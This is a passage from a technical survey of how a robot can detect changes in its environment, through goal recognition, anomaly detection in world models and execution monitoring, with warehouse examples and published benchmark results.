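The 2010 paper replaces the strict test with a probability. Let *O* be the observed actions and *G* a goal. The planner computes the cost of the cheapest plan for *G* that includes *O*, and of the cheapest plan for *G* that doesn't. Call the first cost minus the second Δ. Then

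*P*(*O* | *G*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(βΔ))

The constant β sets how strongly agents prefer plans with a lower cost. If the best plan that includes the observed actions has the same cost as the best plan that avoids them, Δ is 0 and the probability is one half. The probability falls towards 0 as the first plan's cost rises above the second's, and rises towards 1 as it drops below. On the grid, after six steps, the observed path has a cost about 3.2 higher than the alternative if the agent's goal is A, and about 0.8 higher if it is C. With β at 1, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.30, so if A and C were equally likely beforehand, C is now more than seven times as likely as A.

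Ramírez and Geffner tested this on six planning domains, which averaged between 2 and 20 candidate goals each. Using an optimal planner and only a tenth of the agent's actions, their method ranked the true goal among the most likely ones in 75% to 100% of problems, depending on the domain. With half of the actions or more, it always did so. The list of candidates always included the true goal, so the tests don't show what happens when an agent has an unlisted goal.

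### Why the most likely goal can mislead

A recogniser of this kind usually reports the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observations. This is the wrong number to use for detecting change, because one goal can have a high posterior even when the observations are unlikely under every goal. Suppose there are two possible goals, equally likely beforehand, and the observed actions have a probability of 0.001 under one and 0.0001 under the other. Bayes' rule gives the first goal a posterior of 0.001/0.0011, or about 91%.

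The posterior can't show that all the listed goals are wrong, because its probabilities have to add up to 1 over those goals. Freedman and Zilberstein observe in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* that a distribution over the hypotheses only compares them with one another, and that the case where none of them is right is much harder to define in recognition than in planning.

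The information is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the total probability of the observations:

*P*(*O*) = Σ *P*(*O* | *G*) *P*(*G*), summed over all listed goals

In the example this is 0.00055. Computing it would take no extra work, since the recogniser already uses it to make the posterior add up to 1.

Before raising an alarm over a low total, an observer has to compare it with the usual totals for sequences of the same length, because a long sequence of actions is improbable under any model. If a robot passes 20 junctions and takes either of two exits equally often at each, every route has a probability of about one in a million, including the ones it drives every day.

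Another solution is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. Suppose each robot passes three junctions with four exits each, and "something else" gives each of the 64 possible routes a probability of 1/64. The observation from the example is then 28 times as likely under "something else" as under the two listed goals together. If "something else" starts with a probability of 1%, it rises to 22% after one such robot and 89% after two. A robot on an ordinary route that has a probability of 1/4 under the listed goals divides the odds of "something else" by 16. CUSUM adds and subtracts evidence in the same way. Here, an even spread over all routes stands in for the unknown distribution after the change, which works because there are only 64 routes.

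The probabilities from the planning approach don't shrink merely because a sequence is long, but they are not real frequencies. As Ramírez and Geffner explain, the formula considers only the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally cheap plans and only one contains the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of one half when it should be a quarter. The threshold for an alarm therefore has to come from past traffic, not from theory.

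### The closed aisle

Suppose that other robots carry pallets from a junction either to the far shelves or to shelves 10 metres into a side aisle. The far shelves are 30 metres away by the main aisle, 50 by the side aisle and 70 by the next-best route. The main aisle closes. Our robot is parked near the side aisle and sees a loaded robot drive all 25 metres of it without stopping.

With costs in metres and β at 0.2, the probabilities come out as follows, both under the old map and under a map that shows the closure:

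| | Old map | Map with the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the drive if the goal is the far shelves | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the drive if the goal is the side-aisle shelves | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Total, with both goals equally likely | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| Posterior for the far shelves | 88% | 99.7% |

Under the old map, the most likely goal is the far shelves, which is correct. A robot that used only this result would learn where its neighbour was going but nothing about the aisle. But the drive's total probability under the old map is only 0.010, and the drive is 48 times as likely under the map with the closure.

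The robot can make that comparison only if it has the second map. For it to have one, either someone must have listed the closure as a possibility, or the robot must search through possible changes for one that fits, as in fault diagnosis. Without the second map, the robot has only the low total, which has other possible explanations.

The warehouse might have opened a packing station beyond the side aisle, which would give the robots a new goal but leave the old map accurate. Or it might have bought wider robots that don't fit into the main aisle. The map and goals would then be unchanged, but there would be a new kind of actor. In either case, driving through the side aisle is the most efficient way to do the job, and it is as surprising under the old assumptions as it was when the main aisle closed. More drives like it would be stronger evidence that something had changed, but they wouldn't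 help our robot decide what.

Other observations could separate these cases. A closed aisle diverts every robot bound for the far shelves, a new packing station diverts only the robots with an errand there, and a new model of robot changes only the routes of the new machines. If our robot can tell the models apart or see where the pallets end up, it can start to narrow down the explanations. It could also make one trip to the main aisle and look.

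Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka offer another kind of alarm, for changes that somebody has foreseen. It multiplies the probability of each explanation by the harm it would do the observer. In their example, an airport camera records a passenger bending down. The probability is 0.6 that the passenger is picking something up and 0.4 that they are putting a bag down. A recogniser that reports only the most likely explanation would ignore the bag. If an abandoned bag has a harm of 10 and picking something up has a harm of 0, the expected harms are 4 and 0, so the alarm ranks the bag first. In a simulation with 100 dangerous drivers who zigzagged between lanes and 100 safe ones, a threshold on the accumulated harm caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones.

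Our robot could apply this method to the aisle closure. Even if a closed aisle were a fairly unlikely explanation for a detour, checking might be worthwhile before a long trip with a heavy pallet. The method doesn't help with changes that are missing from the library.

### Agents that wander or change their habits

In the aisle example, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on β, which should be lower if the other robots take the shortest route less consistently. Halving β to 0.1 reduces the factor of 48 to under 6. With an alarm threshold of 9.2, as for CUSUM earlier, the number of consecutive detours needed to raise the alarm then rises from three to six. People take detours to talk to a colleague or avoid a draught, so a recogniser watching human workers would need an even lower β and would be slower still. If β is too high, every detour looks like a change.

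The cost model also has to match the agents' own. Other robots may avoid the main aisle at busy times because their software penalises queues. If our robot's model measures cost only in metres, it will classify these sensible detours as wasteful.

This approach also assumes that normal behaviour stays the same. Albrecht and Stone report that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour for simplicity, and that more recent ones allow some adaptation. They list changing behaviour among the field's open problems. A library that never changes will raise alarms whenever the warehouse alters its shift pattern or updates its fleet's software. But if the library keeps adding whatever the other robots do, it will soon include the detour around the closed aisle, and the detector will stop flagging the detour before anyone has acted on it.

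The other robots may also be reacting to our robot. If our robot parks in a busy aisle, the others will drive around it, and their new routes will not be evidence that anything else in the building has changed.

### Models with gaps, and plans that nobody listed

The standard methods assume that the observer's model is right. In *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, Ramírez and Geffner extend the planning approach to uncertain actions and partly hidden states, and assume that the agent and the observer share everything in the model except the agent's goal. This assumption fails when the aisle is closed, because the other robots have received new maps and ours has not.

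*Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) studies a situation much closer to this one, in which the observed agent plans with a complete model while the observer's model has gaps. The gaps are marked as "possible" preconditions and effects of actions, which may or may not be real. For our robot, "the aisle is clear" could be a possible precondition of driving down the main aisle. An observer's model with *k* such marks could stand for up to 2ᵏ complete models.

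Pereira avoids going through them all by using landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, a robot must pick up a pallet before it can deliver it. His recognisers use landmarks, including some that depend on the uncertain parts of the model, to estimate which goal the agent is approaching. He reports that they were more accurate than the original recognisers at most levels of incompleteness on test problems made by removing information from complete models.

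This makes goal recognition more robust, but it doesn't detect changes. The recogniser assumes that actions succeed under the most optimistic conditions, so it ignores possible preconditions. In the warehouse, it would keep treating the main aisle as open. The marks would be more useful to our robot if it compared the versions of the model directly, as in the table above. Each mark would then supply a hypothesis about a change, but somebody has to mark the right places beforehand.

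Pereira's other approach uses neural networks to learn an approximate model of continuous motion from past transitions, so nobody has to mark the gaps. But after a change, the model describes the old environment until it has learned from enough new transitions, and our robot has none from the closed aisle. Both approaches also assume that the true goal is on the list of candidates.

The problem of unlisted plans is old. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) argued that most recognisers relied on a complete set of stored plans and "simply fail" when they meet a novel one. It proposed supplying new planning information on demand and repairing the current explanations instead of recomputing them all. It concentrated on the repair and left open where the new information would come from, which is the harder part for a robot that has to discover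 a change unaided.

Some later methods get the new information from the observed behaviour. Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Rovatsos and colleagues that compares each new agent with a set of known types and creates a new type if none is close enough. Iglesias and colleagues add new models of behaviour when the existing ones prove insufficient. In both methods, the decision to add a model could also serve as an alarm. That decision requires a rule for how different the behaviour must be, which brings back the tradeoff between detection and false alarms.

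Adding a new type may not always be worth the trouble. In a grid-world pursuit game, Barrett and colleagues found that an agent could do well with partners whose types it didn't have, if it had similar enough ones. A new kind of warehouse robot that drives much like the old ones would be a nuisance change, and our robot could safely treat it as one of the familiar types.

### The wet floor, the new pallet and the green wall

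The other three changes show how much plan recognition depends on the observed agents. Our robot can learn about the wet floor from the other agents only if they respond to it, say by taking another route, or by slowing down if the library includes their usual speeds. If they slip and carry on, the robot has no change of plan to recognise, and would find out sooner when its own wheels slipped.

The case of the new pallet is similar. If the other robots lift it as usual, their plans look the same as before, regardless of what our robot's camera detects. If they start leaving such pallets at the dock, a recogniser might flag the interrupted deliveries, but it could not trace them to the pallet's shape.

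The green wall doesn't set off the alarm, because the paint doesn't change how any of the robots drive. Missing this change is an advantage, and the method also misses every other change that gives the other agents no reason to act differently. It can still raise false alarms when their needs differ from ours. A new charging station for another model of robot could reroute half the traffic and set off the alarm, even though our robot can't use the station and all its own routes are still open.

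## Anomaly detection in observations and transitions

Plan recognition can reveal a change only if other agents react to it. Anomaly detection works with an agent's own observations, such as the slips that our robot's sensors record on the wet floor. It requires a record of what the robot observed before the change, but no list of goals or plans.

### Unfamiliar observations and unfamiliar transitions

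The new pallet looks unlike anything in the robot's stored images, so a single picture of it could be enough to raise an alarm. On the wet floor, every observation is ordinary, because the robot has often stood at both 12 metres and 12.7 metres along the aisle. But it has no record of starting at 12 metres, driving one metre and ending up at 12.7.

An observation detector estimates how probable an observation *x* was in the old data. A transition detector estimates *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. An observation detector would miss the wet floor, since the robot still visits the same places. A transition detector could easily miss the pallet, because a model that predicts each image from the last one makes a large error only on the first image that shows the pallet. After that, it only has to predict that the pallet will still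 be there.

The two kinds of detector also respond differently when the robot's work changes. If most orders start coming from the far dock, the camera will mostly record that part of the building, and an observation detector that tracks the overall mix of images may raise an alarm. A transition detector won't, because the dynamics haven't changed.

### Scoring a single observation

If the robot already has a classifier that labels what is in its camera images, the anomaly score that takes the least extra computation is the classifier's confidence. The network assigns a number to each known class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If the highest probability is low, that counts as a sign of something new.

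However, softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. If a familiar pallet gets 6, 2 and 1 for the three known kinds, the first kind has a probability of 97.6%. A new pallet that fits all three badly might get 1, −3 and −4, which also gives the first kind a probability of 97.6%. The posterior in plan recognition has the same flaw.

Several methods reduce this problem. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks, which may disagree about an unfamiliar image. ODIN alters the image slightly and rescales the inputs to softmax, which can separate familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly. NDCC fits a normal distribution to the network's internal features for each class and measures the distance from an image to the nearest class. These distances don't have to add up to a fixed total, so an image can be far from every class.

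Reconstruction error is an anomaly score that doesn't require classes. It measures the difference between an input and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. If it is trained only on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and new ones badly. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) uses this score to steer a robot's planner away from predicted states that its world model did not learn about. In simulation, with the best setting for each task, the average distance from the goal fell from 1.39 to 1.01 in a rope task and from 9.2 to 5.4 in a cloth task, but each task had only five scenes.

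Using the score this way does not detect environment changes, because the autoencoder scores the states a plan is predicted to reach, not what the robot then observes. For a drive across the wet floor, the predicted states would all be familiar, so the score would be low.

### NovelCraft

In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) tested these scores on images from an agent that builds a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. In some episodes they added objects that normal episodes lack, such as a jukebox or explosives. The images show the agent's view as it moves, so a new object is often small or half hidden, as it would be for our robot. They counted only images in which the object filled at least 1% of the pixels.

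The training set contained about 130,000 normal images. Feeney and colleagues weighted the test results as if a quarter of the images were novel. One of the methods, the one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the normal data.

| Method | AUC | False alarm rate when it catches 95% of novel images | Novel images caught when 80% of alarms are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCC | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6% |
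| ODIN | 0.70 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.69 | 78% | 2.7% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.58 | 90% | 0% |
| Ensemble of five classifiers | 0.55 | 100% | 2.9% |

The ensemble has the lowest AUC but catches the most novel images when false alarms must be rare, which shows that AUC is a poor guide to performance at a single threshold. Even the ensemble caught under 3% of novel images at that setting. The classifiers used an image network from 2015, so newer networks might do better.

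Feeney and colleagues also scored whole episodes in which the game worked differently, for example because a fence blocked the trees or a thief hindered the agent. The autoencoder's AUC was 0.82. A second detector used the game's record of positions and possessions instead of images. It predicted each frame from the previous five and used the error as its score, which also gave an AUC of 0.82. Adding the two scores raised the AUC to 0.85.

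With the threshold set so that 95% of alarms were correct, the combined detector caught 75% of the changed episodes, after about 13 frames on average. It also flagged 22% of the normal episodes. Few alarms were false because most of the test episodes contained a change (about 85%, based on the reported rates). If only one episode in 100 contained a change, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

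### Fitting the tail: the WOW-agent

An anomaly threshold must separate the most extreme normal values from abnormal ones. A Gaussian fitted to all the data can model those extremes badly, because the bulk of the data determines its shape. Extreme value theory models them directly. Under mild conditions, the largest of many independent measurements, suitably rescaled, can follow only one of three families of distributions, one of which is a mirrored form of the Weibull distribution. This holds however the measurements themselves are distributed.

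A detector can therefore fit a Weibull distribution to just the most extreme normal values:

*F*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−((*x* − μ)/σ)^ξ)

Here μ sets the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. Solving *F*(*x*) = *p* gives a threshold of μ + σ(−ln(1 − *p*))^(1/ξ). If the fit to our robot's largest shortfalls had μ = 2, σ = 1 and ξ = 2, the threshold for *p* = 0.99 would be about 4.1.

Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, used this method in a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing task, with balls flying around the cart. Their WOW-agent simulates each possible action one or two steps ahead. It checks both observations and transitions by monitoring 64 variables: 34 starting positions, 9 speeds and 21 errors in its own predictions. They fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each variable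 from 3,000 normal runs. The agent adds up the resulting probabilities at each step, compares their distribution over an episode with the normal one, and accumulates the evidence across episodes.

A separate team designed the changes and kept them secret. There were 90 runs for each type of change. The agent detected the change in every run, after about 4 episodes when the balls themselves were different (for instance in number or size) and about 9 when they moved differently (for instance by aiming at the cart). It never raised a false alarm. A version that fitted normal distributions instead raised false alarms in about a quarter of the runs, even when it ignored deviations of less than three standard deviations. Without that threshold, it raised false alarms in every run.

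The WOW-agent detected only 3% of the changes in relations (Boult and colleagues mention floor tilt and friction) and 1% of the changes in how the balls interact. They point out that these were nuisance changes, since the agent balanced the pole as well as before. That can't explain the misses, because the agent also performed normally in 93% of the runs with different balls, and it detected the change in all of those. Their other explanations are more convincing. The agent could not restore the simulator's exact state when looking ahead, so small effects of friction may have disappeared in the resulting error. It also merged data from all the balls into single minimum and maximum values, which would hide any pattern between one ball and another. The misses matter more here than the perfect scores because friction is the closest match to our wet floor.

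### Prediction error in a learned world model

An agent with a learned world model already predicts the next state, so it can detect anomalous transitions by comparing its predictions with what happens. The simplest anomaly score is the size of the prediction error. If the model also predicts a spread, a better score is the surprisal, −log *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which is high when the model gave the outcome a low probability. For example, a drive that ends 30 centimetres short of the predicted position is very surprising if the predicted spread was 3 centimetres, but not if it was 30.

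Either score still needs a threshold. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) propose getting this threshold from the world model itself. They use DreamerV2, which compresses each camera image *x* into a short code *z*, called the latent state, and keeps a running summary *h* of earlier states and actions.

At every step, the model predicts a distribution over *z* from the history *h* alone, then estimates another from *h* and the current image. Training pushes these two distributions towards each other, so they are nearly the same in a familiar world. The KL divergence between them measures how much the image differs from what the model predicted from *h*.

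For the threshold, Zollicoffer and colleagues replace the history with an empty one, *h*₀, and compute two more estimates. One uses only the image, and the other uses neither history nor image. The detector raises an alarm when

KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*)] > KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀)] − KL[*p*(*z* | *h*, *x*) ‖ *p*(*z* | *h*₀, *x*)]

The left side is the error of the prediction from history. The right side, which serves as the threshold, is how much closer the image-only estimate is to the full estimate than a blind guess is. Suppose the full estimate is normally 20 units from the blind guess and 6 from the image-only estimate. The threshold is then 14, and a history-based prediction that is off by 2 raises no alarm. After a change, the image may fit nothing the model has learned, and these distances might become 18 and 11. The threshold then drops to 7, and if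 the error of the history-based prediction rises to, say, 12, it raises an alarm. If the right side is negative, an alarm is certain, because the left side is a KL divergence and can't be below zero.

This removes the need to choose a threshold, which would require some idea of how large the change will be. But operators also can't choose the tradeoff, for example by limiting false alarms to at most one in 10,000 steps. The method's theoretical justification assumes a correct model whose history-based predictions match the full estimates exactly, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

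### How well the KL bound worked

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world, four Atari video games and four simulated control tasks. They then ran each agent, without retraining it, in altered versions of these environments for 300 episodes per change. They measured detection delay in steps from when the change was first observable.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the bound with two other methods. One, a pixel comparison, turns the two main estimates of *z* back into images and averages the difference between their pixels. The other, RIQN, dates from 2021. It uses five networks to predict each feature of the next observation and runs a CUSUM on the errors for each feature. Both methods need thresholds, which the team tuned for each environment. The table gives some of the results.

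| Change | KL bound: delay, AUC | Pixel comparison: delay, AUC | RIQN: delay, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: agent is teleported | under 0.01, 0.99 | 0.08, 0.96 | 6.3, 0.95 |
| Freeway: cars change colour | under 0.01, over 0.99 | 1.8, over 0.99 | 2.6, over 0.99 |
| Boxing: one-armed boxer | 53, 0.71 | 23, 0.61 | 348, 0.51 |
| Walker: lower friction | 17, 0.96 | 2.4, 0.94 | 11, 0.70 |
| Humanoid: lower friction | 60, 0.75 | 17, 0.85 | 53, 0.55 |
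| Quadruped: lower damping | 90, 0.51 | 49, 0.45 | 94, 0.43 |

The KL bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. RIQN's was between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, 52% in the grid world and as high as 68% in one control task, so its short delays there are weak evidence that it detects changes quickly. The pixel comparison's rate was at most 4% in the grid world and the Atari games, and averaged at most 1% in the control tasks. It also detected the friction changes sooner than the KL bound. It may therefore be preferable when friction changes are the main concern, although the tuning gave it an advantage that an agent facing an unforeseen change wouldn't have.

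"At most 1%" is also a weak limit if it applies per step, because it allows about one false alarm every 100 steps. The quadruped's AUC of 0.51 means that its scores were about as high before the change in damping as after it. A detector that ignored the change and raised an alarm at random on one step in 100 would have an average delay of about 100 steps, close to the 90 in the table and the 113 for higher damping.

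The bound also worked with a transformer-based world model, but more slowly, with delays of 3 to 13 steps in Freeway, where DreamerV2 had almost none. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the agent's action probabilities could signal a change. It had little relation to the surprise in the agent's world model, so an agent can strongly favor one action even when its model no longer matches the environment.

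### Three standard deviations on a real vehicle

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses a simpler rule with DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. At each step, the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards. The observation residual is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual values over those 15 steps and all observed variables, and the reward residual is the same average for rewards. Either residual triggers an alarm if it is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean.

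Domberg and Schildbach tested the method on a simulated walking figure with a weakened joint, a simulated four-legged robot with one slow leg, and a real one-tenth-scale car. The weakened joint and the slow leg reduced the reward, and the method detected both quickly. Moving the car's controller from simulation to the real track sharply increased the observation residual. They plot these results but give no detection rates, delays or false alarm rates.

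False alarms could be frequent. A normally distributed residual is more than three standard deviations above its mean about once in 740 steps, which would be once every 37 seconds at the car's 20 steps a second. High values would come in clusters, though, because the 15-step averages overlap. The alarm may also never go off if the floor gets wetter slowly enough, because the moving baseline rises with the error.

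In one test, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the car's rear wheels, which reduced their grip much as a wet floor would. The car sometimes spun out of control in corners, and its reward fell by about 20%, but the observation residual hardly changed. The model's predictions of how fast the car was turning were clearly wrong, but they suggest that averaging over all the variables hid this.

Averaging errors across variables can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose there are 20 independent variables of equal spread, and the error in one rises by four standard deviations. The average then rises by only 0.9 of its own standard deviations, well below a threshold of three. Checking each variable separately would catch the rise, but with normally distributed errors, the 20 checks would increase the false alarm rate per step from 0.13% to about 2.7%. RIQN checks each feature separately,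 which may partly explain its many false alarms.

### CUSUM on prediction errors

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) introduced MBCD, which replaces the single-step threshold with CUSUM. MBCD keeps a separate world model for each set of conditions it has encountered. Each model is an ensemble of networks that predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and the reward. A running total for each stored model tracks whether that model fits recent transitions better than the current one.

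The agent has no stored model for conditions it has never met, so MBCD compares the current model with an imaginary one whose prediction misses the actual outcome by δ standard deviations. For a single variable, if the current model misses by *z* standard deviations, the total changes by (*z*² − δ²)/2. MBCD can therefore work without knowing the distribution after the change, because it needs only the tolerance δ.

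For our robot, *z*² averages 1 on the dry floor and 2 on the wet floor, where the mean shortfall has moved by one standard deviation. With δ at 1.2, the total drifts down by 0.22 per metre on the dry floor and up by 0.28 on the wet one, so it reaches a threshold of 9.2 after about 33 metres on the wet floor, compared with 18 for CUSUM when it had the right distribution. The version with δ would also detect a floor coating that made the robot overshoot. But with δ at 1.5, the total would drift down on the wet floor too, and any alarm would occur only by chance.

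CUSUM's false alarm guarantee assumes a fixed alternative, but MBCD's imaginary model changes with every observation. Alegre and colleagues still apply the usual bound of *e*ʰ steps. In the example with δ at 1.2, the same reasoning supports only about *e* to the power 0.54*h*, which for an *h* of 9.2 is roughly 150 steps instead of 10,000. They set *h* at around 100, which leaves a large margin if the model's predicted spread is right. But if the real errors are 30% larger than predicted, *z*² averages 1.69, which is more than δ² even when the floor has not changed. The total then climbs steadily and eventually triggers a false alarm at any threshold. MBCD reduces this risk by starting detection only after a warm-up period, once the networks in the ensemble roughly agree.

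The main test used Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and introduced a faulty joint, a headwind and new target speeds. The totals crossed the threshold within a few steps of most changes, but MBCD treated the wind as part of the default conditions because it barely altered the transitions. When conditions changed every 25 steps after an initial training period, the agent collected almost as much reward as one that had the best policy for each condition and switched without delay. The evidence is again plotted runs without detection rates.

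### Surprisal in smart homes

Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, report full detection figures for a method that accumulates evidence over days. Their system, OTACON, works alongside a classifier that uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to infer what a resident is doing. OTACON fits a probability model to the normal sensor data and computes the surprisal of each new record. A change-point detector then looks for a lasting shift in the distribution of surprisal values, so a single odd record need not set off an alarm.

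The data came from recordings of four real homes, extended with a generator. Each trial lasted 200 days, and the change came at a random point between days 30 and 50. There were 90 trials for each of the eight SAIL-ON types, and the system's developers did not learn what the changes were until afterwards. As before, the delay covers only correctly detected trials (CDT).

| Change | CDT | Trials with a false alarm | Delay in days |
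|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 103 |
| Resident's habits shift by months | 94% | 3% | 14 |
| Another resident's behaviour mixed in | 90% | 2% | 6.5 |
| All sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1% | 95 |
| Visitors | 91% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Cold makes motion sensors fire at random | 57% | 11% | 37 |
| Resident pretends to leave home | 87% | 0% | 19 |
| Activities speed up | 22% | 0% | 48 |

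The three changes with the lowest CDT had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, and Holder and colleagues treat them as nuisance changes. Missing them matters little for an agent that only has to classify activities. But missing a change in the bedroom sensors might matter to the family of an elderly resident, since a later fall there could go unrecorded.

Two standard methods for detecting drift did worse than OTACON overall, even after tuning. The first tracks the classifier's error rate and raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials for every type of change. The second compares each feature's recent distribution with its old one and raises an alarm once 60% of the features have shifted. It raised a false alarm in more than 60% of trials for five of the eight types, but it beat OTACON on the cold homes, with a CDT of 90% and slightly fewer false alarms. That makes sense, because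 a rule that counts shifted features suits a change that affects all the motion sensors slightly, as the cold did.

### Rare events, noise, generalization and paint

These methods all rely on three assumptions, any of which can fail: the training data cover normal conditions, the model makes only small errors on those data, and its errors grow when the environment changes.

Rare but normal events break the first assumption. Suppose pallets stand in the aisles of our robot's warehouse during a yearly stocktake. If the training data came from ordinary weeks, the stocktake will look like an environment change. Zollicoffer and colleagues saw a similar problem in the grid world. They disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct if it came when the agent interacted with the fake goal. The detector's accuracy was only 49%, because it often raised the alarm when the agent turned round and saw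 the back of an open door. The door had not changed, but a well-trained agent had no reason to look back, so the world model's training data hardly ever included that view. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 91%. They could fix the problem because they knew which view was missing, but nobody can list every rare event in a warehouse.

Unpredictable noise challenges the second assumption. Suppose a screen on the warehouse wall shows one of 16 safety notices at random. No model can predict the next notice, so a detector that measures raw image error gets a high score at every switch and needs a higher threshold. In principle, the KL bound handles the screen better. If the latent state stores the notice separately from everything else, the unpredictable notice adds log 16, about 2.8, to the error of the history-based prediction. It adds the same amount to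 the threshold, because the notice can be identified from the image but not predicted without it, so the two additions cancel out. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test this case, since the noise in their noise experiments was itself the change.

Noise makes real changes harder to detect even when a model has learned it correctly. If the normal spread of our robot's driving distance doubled, the same leak would shift the mean by half a standard deviation instead of one. CUSUM would need about 74 metres rather than 18 to detect the leak, even if it used the correct post-change distribution.

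The third assumption fails when a network generalizes to the changed world. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct planks and edges may reconstruct a new pallet made of them almost perfectly. A world model that uses recent steps as input may adjust to a slippery floor after the first few slips and predict the later ones accurately, so only the early prediction errors can reveal the change. This is harmless if the agent's behaviour adapts equally well, as MBCD's did in the wind. But behaviour doesn't always adapt. The car with socks on its wheels still took corners too fast, even though its average prediction error hardly changed.

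The green wall is a problem because it satisfies the third assumption. The KL bound raised an alarm at once when the cars in Freeway changed colour, and it would probably do the same for the paint. The robot can avoid this by applying the detector only to its laser scans and wheel measurements, which the paint doesn't affect, but it would then also miss a freshly painted red line that marks a no-entry zone. It could instead act on an alarm only when performance has suffered, as OTACON does when deciding whether to retrain its classifier. Like monitoring deliveries per hour, this ignores the paint but delays any response to the wet floor.

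Once the other robots have changed their routes because of the closed aisle, a traffic model could assign a low probability to a loaded robot turning into the side aisle, and the surprisal would build up as more robots did so. Unlike plan recognition, this method requires no list of goals, but it also doesn't show the observing robot where the others are going, which it would need to know to infer that an aisle had closed.

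## Monitoring the agent's own plan

Anomaly detectors learn what is normal from past data. A robot that plans with a domain model can also get expectations from its plan, because choosing a sequence of actions already involves working out what each action requires and what it will do. If the plan is to drive to the dock and lift a pallet, the robot should be at the dock after the first action and have a pallet on its forks after the second. If the forks were empty, the robot could detect that something was wrong even if it had never lifted a pallet before.

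Researchers call this kind of checking execution monitoring. *Execution Monitoring* (Fritz, 2005) connects the need for it to what John McCarthy called the qualification problem: nobody can list all the conditions under which an action has its intended effect. Every domain model therefore has gaps, and a plan that is correct according to the model can still fail.

### Four checks on a delivery

Suppose the robot's goal is to get a pallet onto shelf 7. Its plan is to drive to the dock, lift the pallet, drive to the shelf and put the pallet down. It can make four kinds of check along the way.

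| Check | What the robot compares with its observations | Example of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What the next action requires | The robot reaches the dock and the pallet isn't there |
| Effects | What the last action should have done | The forks are empty after the lift |
| Reachability | What the rest of the plan requires | Somebody fills shelf 7 while the robot is on its way to the dock |
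| Performance | The usual time, cost or reward | The pallet arrives, but the trip takes twice as long as usual |

*A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, by Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, describes an agent that uses the first two checks while crafting pogo sticks in a Minecraft-like world. Before each action, a component called the goal manager checks the preconditions. If a precondition doesn't hold but should, given the earlier states, the goal manager counts this as a novelty. After the action, it checks whether the low-level controller reported a failure and whether the expected effects appeared, since a controller can report success when they haven't. It also compares the whole expected state with the observed one, so it can flag a change even when the task is going well. The planner provides another signal when it finds no plan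 for a goal that should be achievable, for instance because the world no longer contains a crafting table.

A failed precondition and a missing effect suggest different problems. If the pallet is not at the dock, the robot was wrong about the state of the world, but its model of lifting may be fine. If the pallet was there but the forks are empty after the lift, the model of lifting may be wrong, although a single failure could also be bad luck.

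The reachability check dates back to Shakey, an early mobile robot. Fritz describes Shakey's execution system, PLANEX, which Fikes and colleagues presented in 1972. For each point in a plan, PLANEX stored the conditions under which the remaining actions would reach the goal. Working backwards from the goal produces these conditions. Before the robot puts the pallet down, it must be at shelf 7 with the pallet on its forks, and the shelf must be free. Before it drives there, the pallet must be on its forks, the shelf must be free and the route must be open. Before it lifts the pallet, the robot and the pallet must be at the dock, the forks must be empty, the shelf must be free and the route must be open.

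A planner that searches backwards from the goal already computes these conditions, so, as Fritz points out, the monitor gets them without extra computation. Other systems instead simulate the rest of the plan from the current state, which uses less memory but takes time during the delivery.

PLANEX tests the sets of conditions from last to first and carries out the action for the first set that holds. If a colleague has already put the pallet on shelf 7, the robot stops, because it has reached its goal. If the pallet slips off during the lift, the robot tries again. If no set holds, the plan has failed and the robot needs a new one.

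The retries can go on forever if the model is wrong. Suppose the robot's forks cannot lift the new kind of pallet at all. After each attempt, the conditions for lifting hold again, so PLANEX tries again. If only some attempts fail, the robot eventually succeeds, but the procedure doesn't record that lifting has become harder. The operators of an agent that recovers well from failures can therefore miss a change unless the agent also counts the failures.

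### Which discrepancies matter

The stored conditions contain only what the plan requires. Wall colour is not among them, so fresh paint does not affect a reachability check, and the robot needs no rule about nuisance changes. Comparing the whole predicted state with the observed one would flag the paint if the robot's model included colour.

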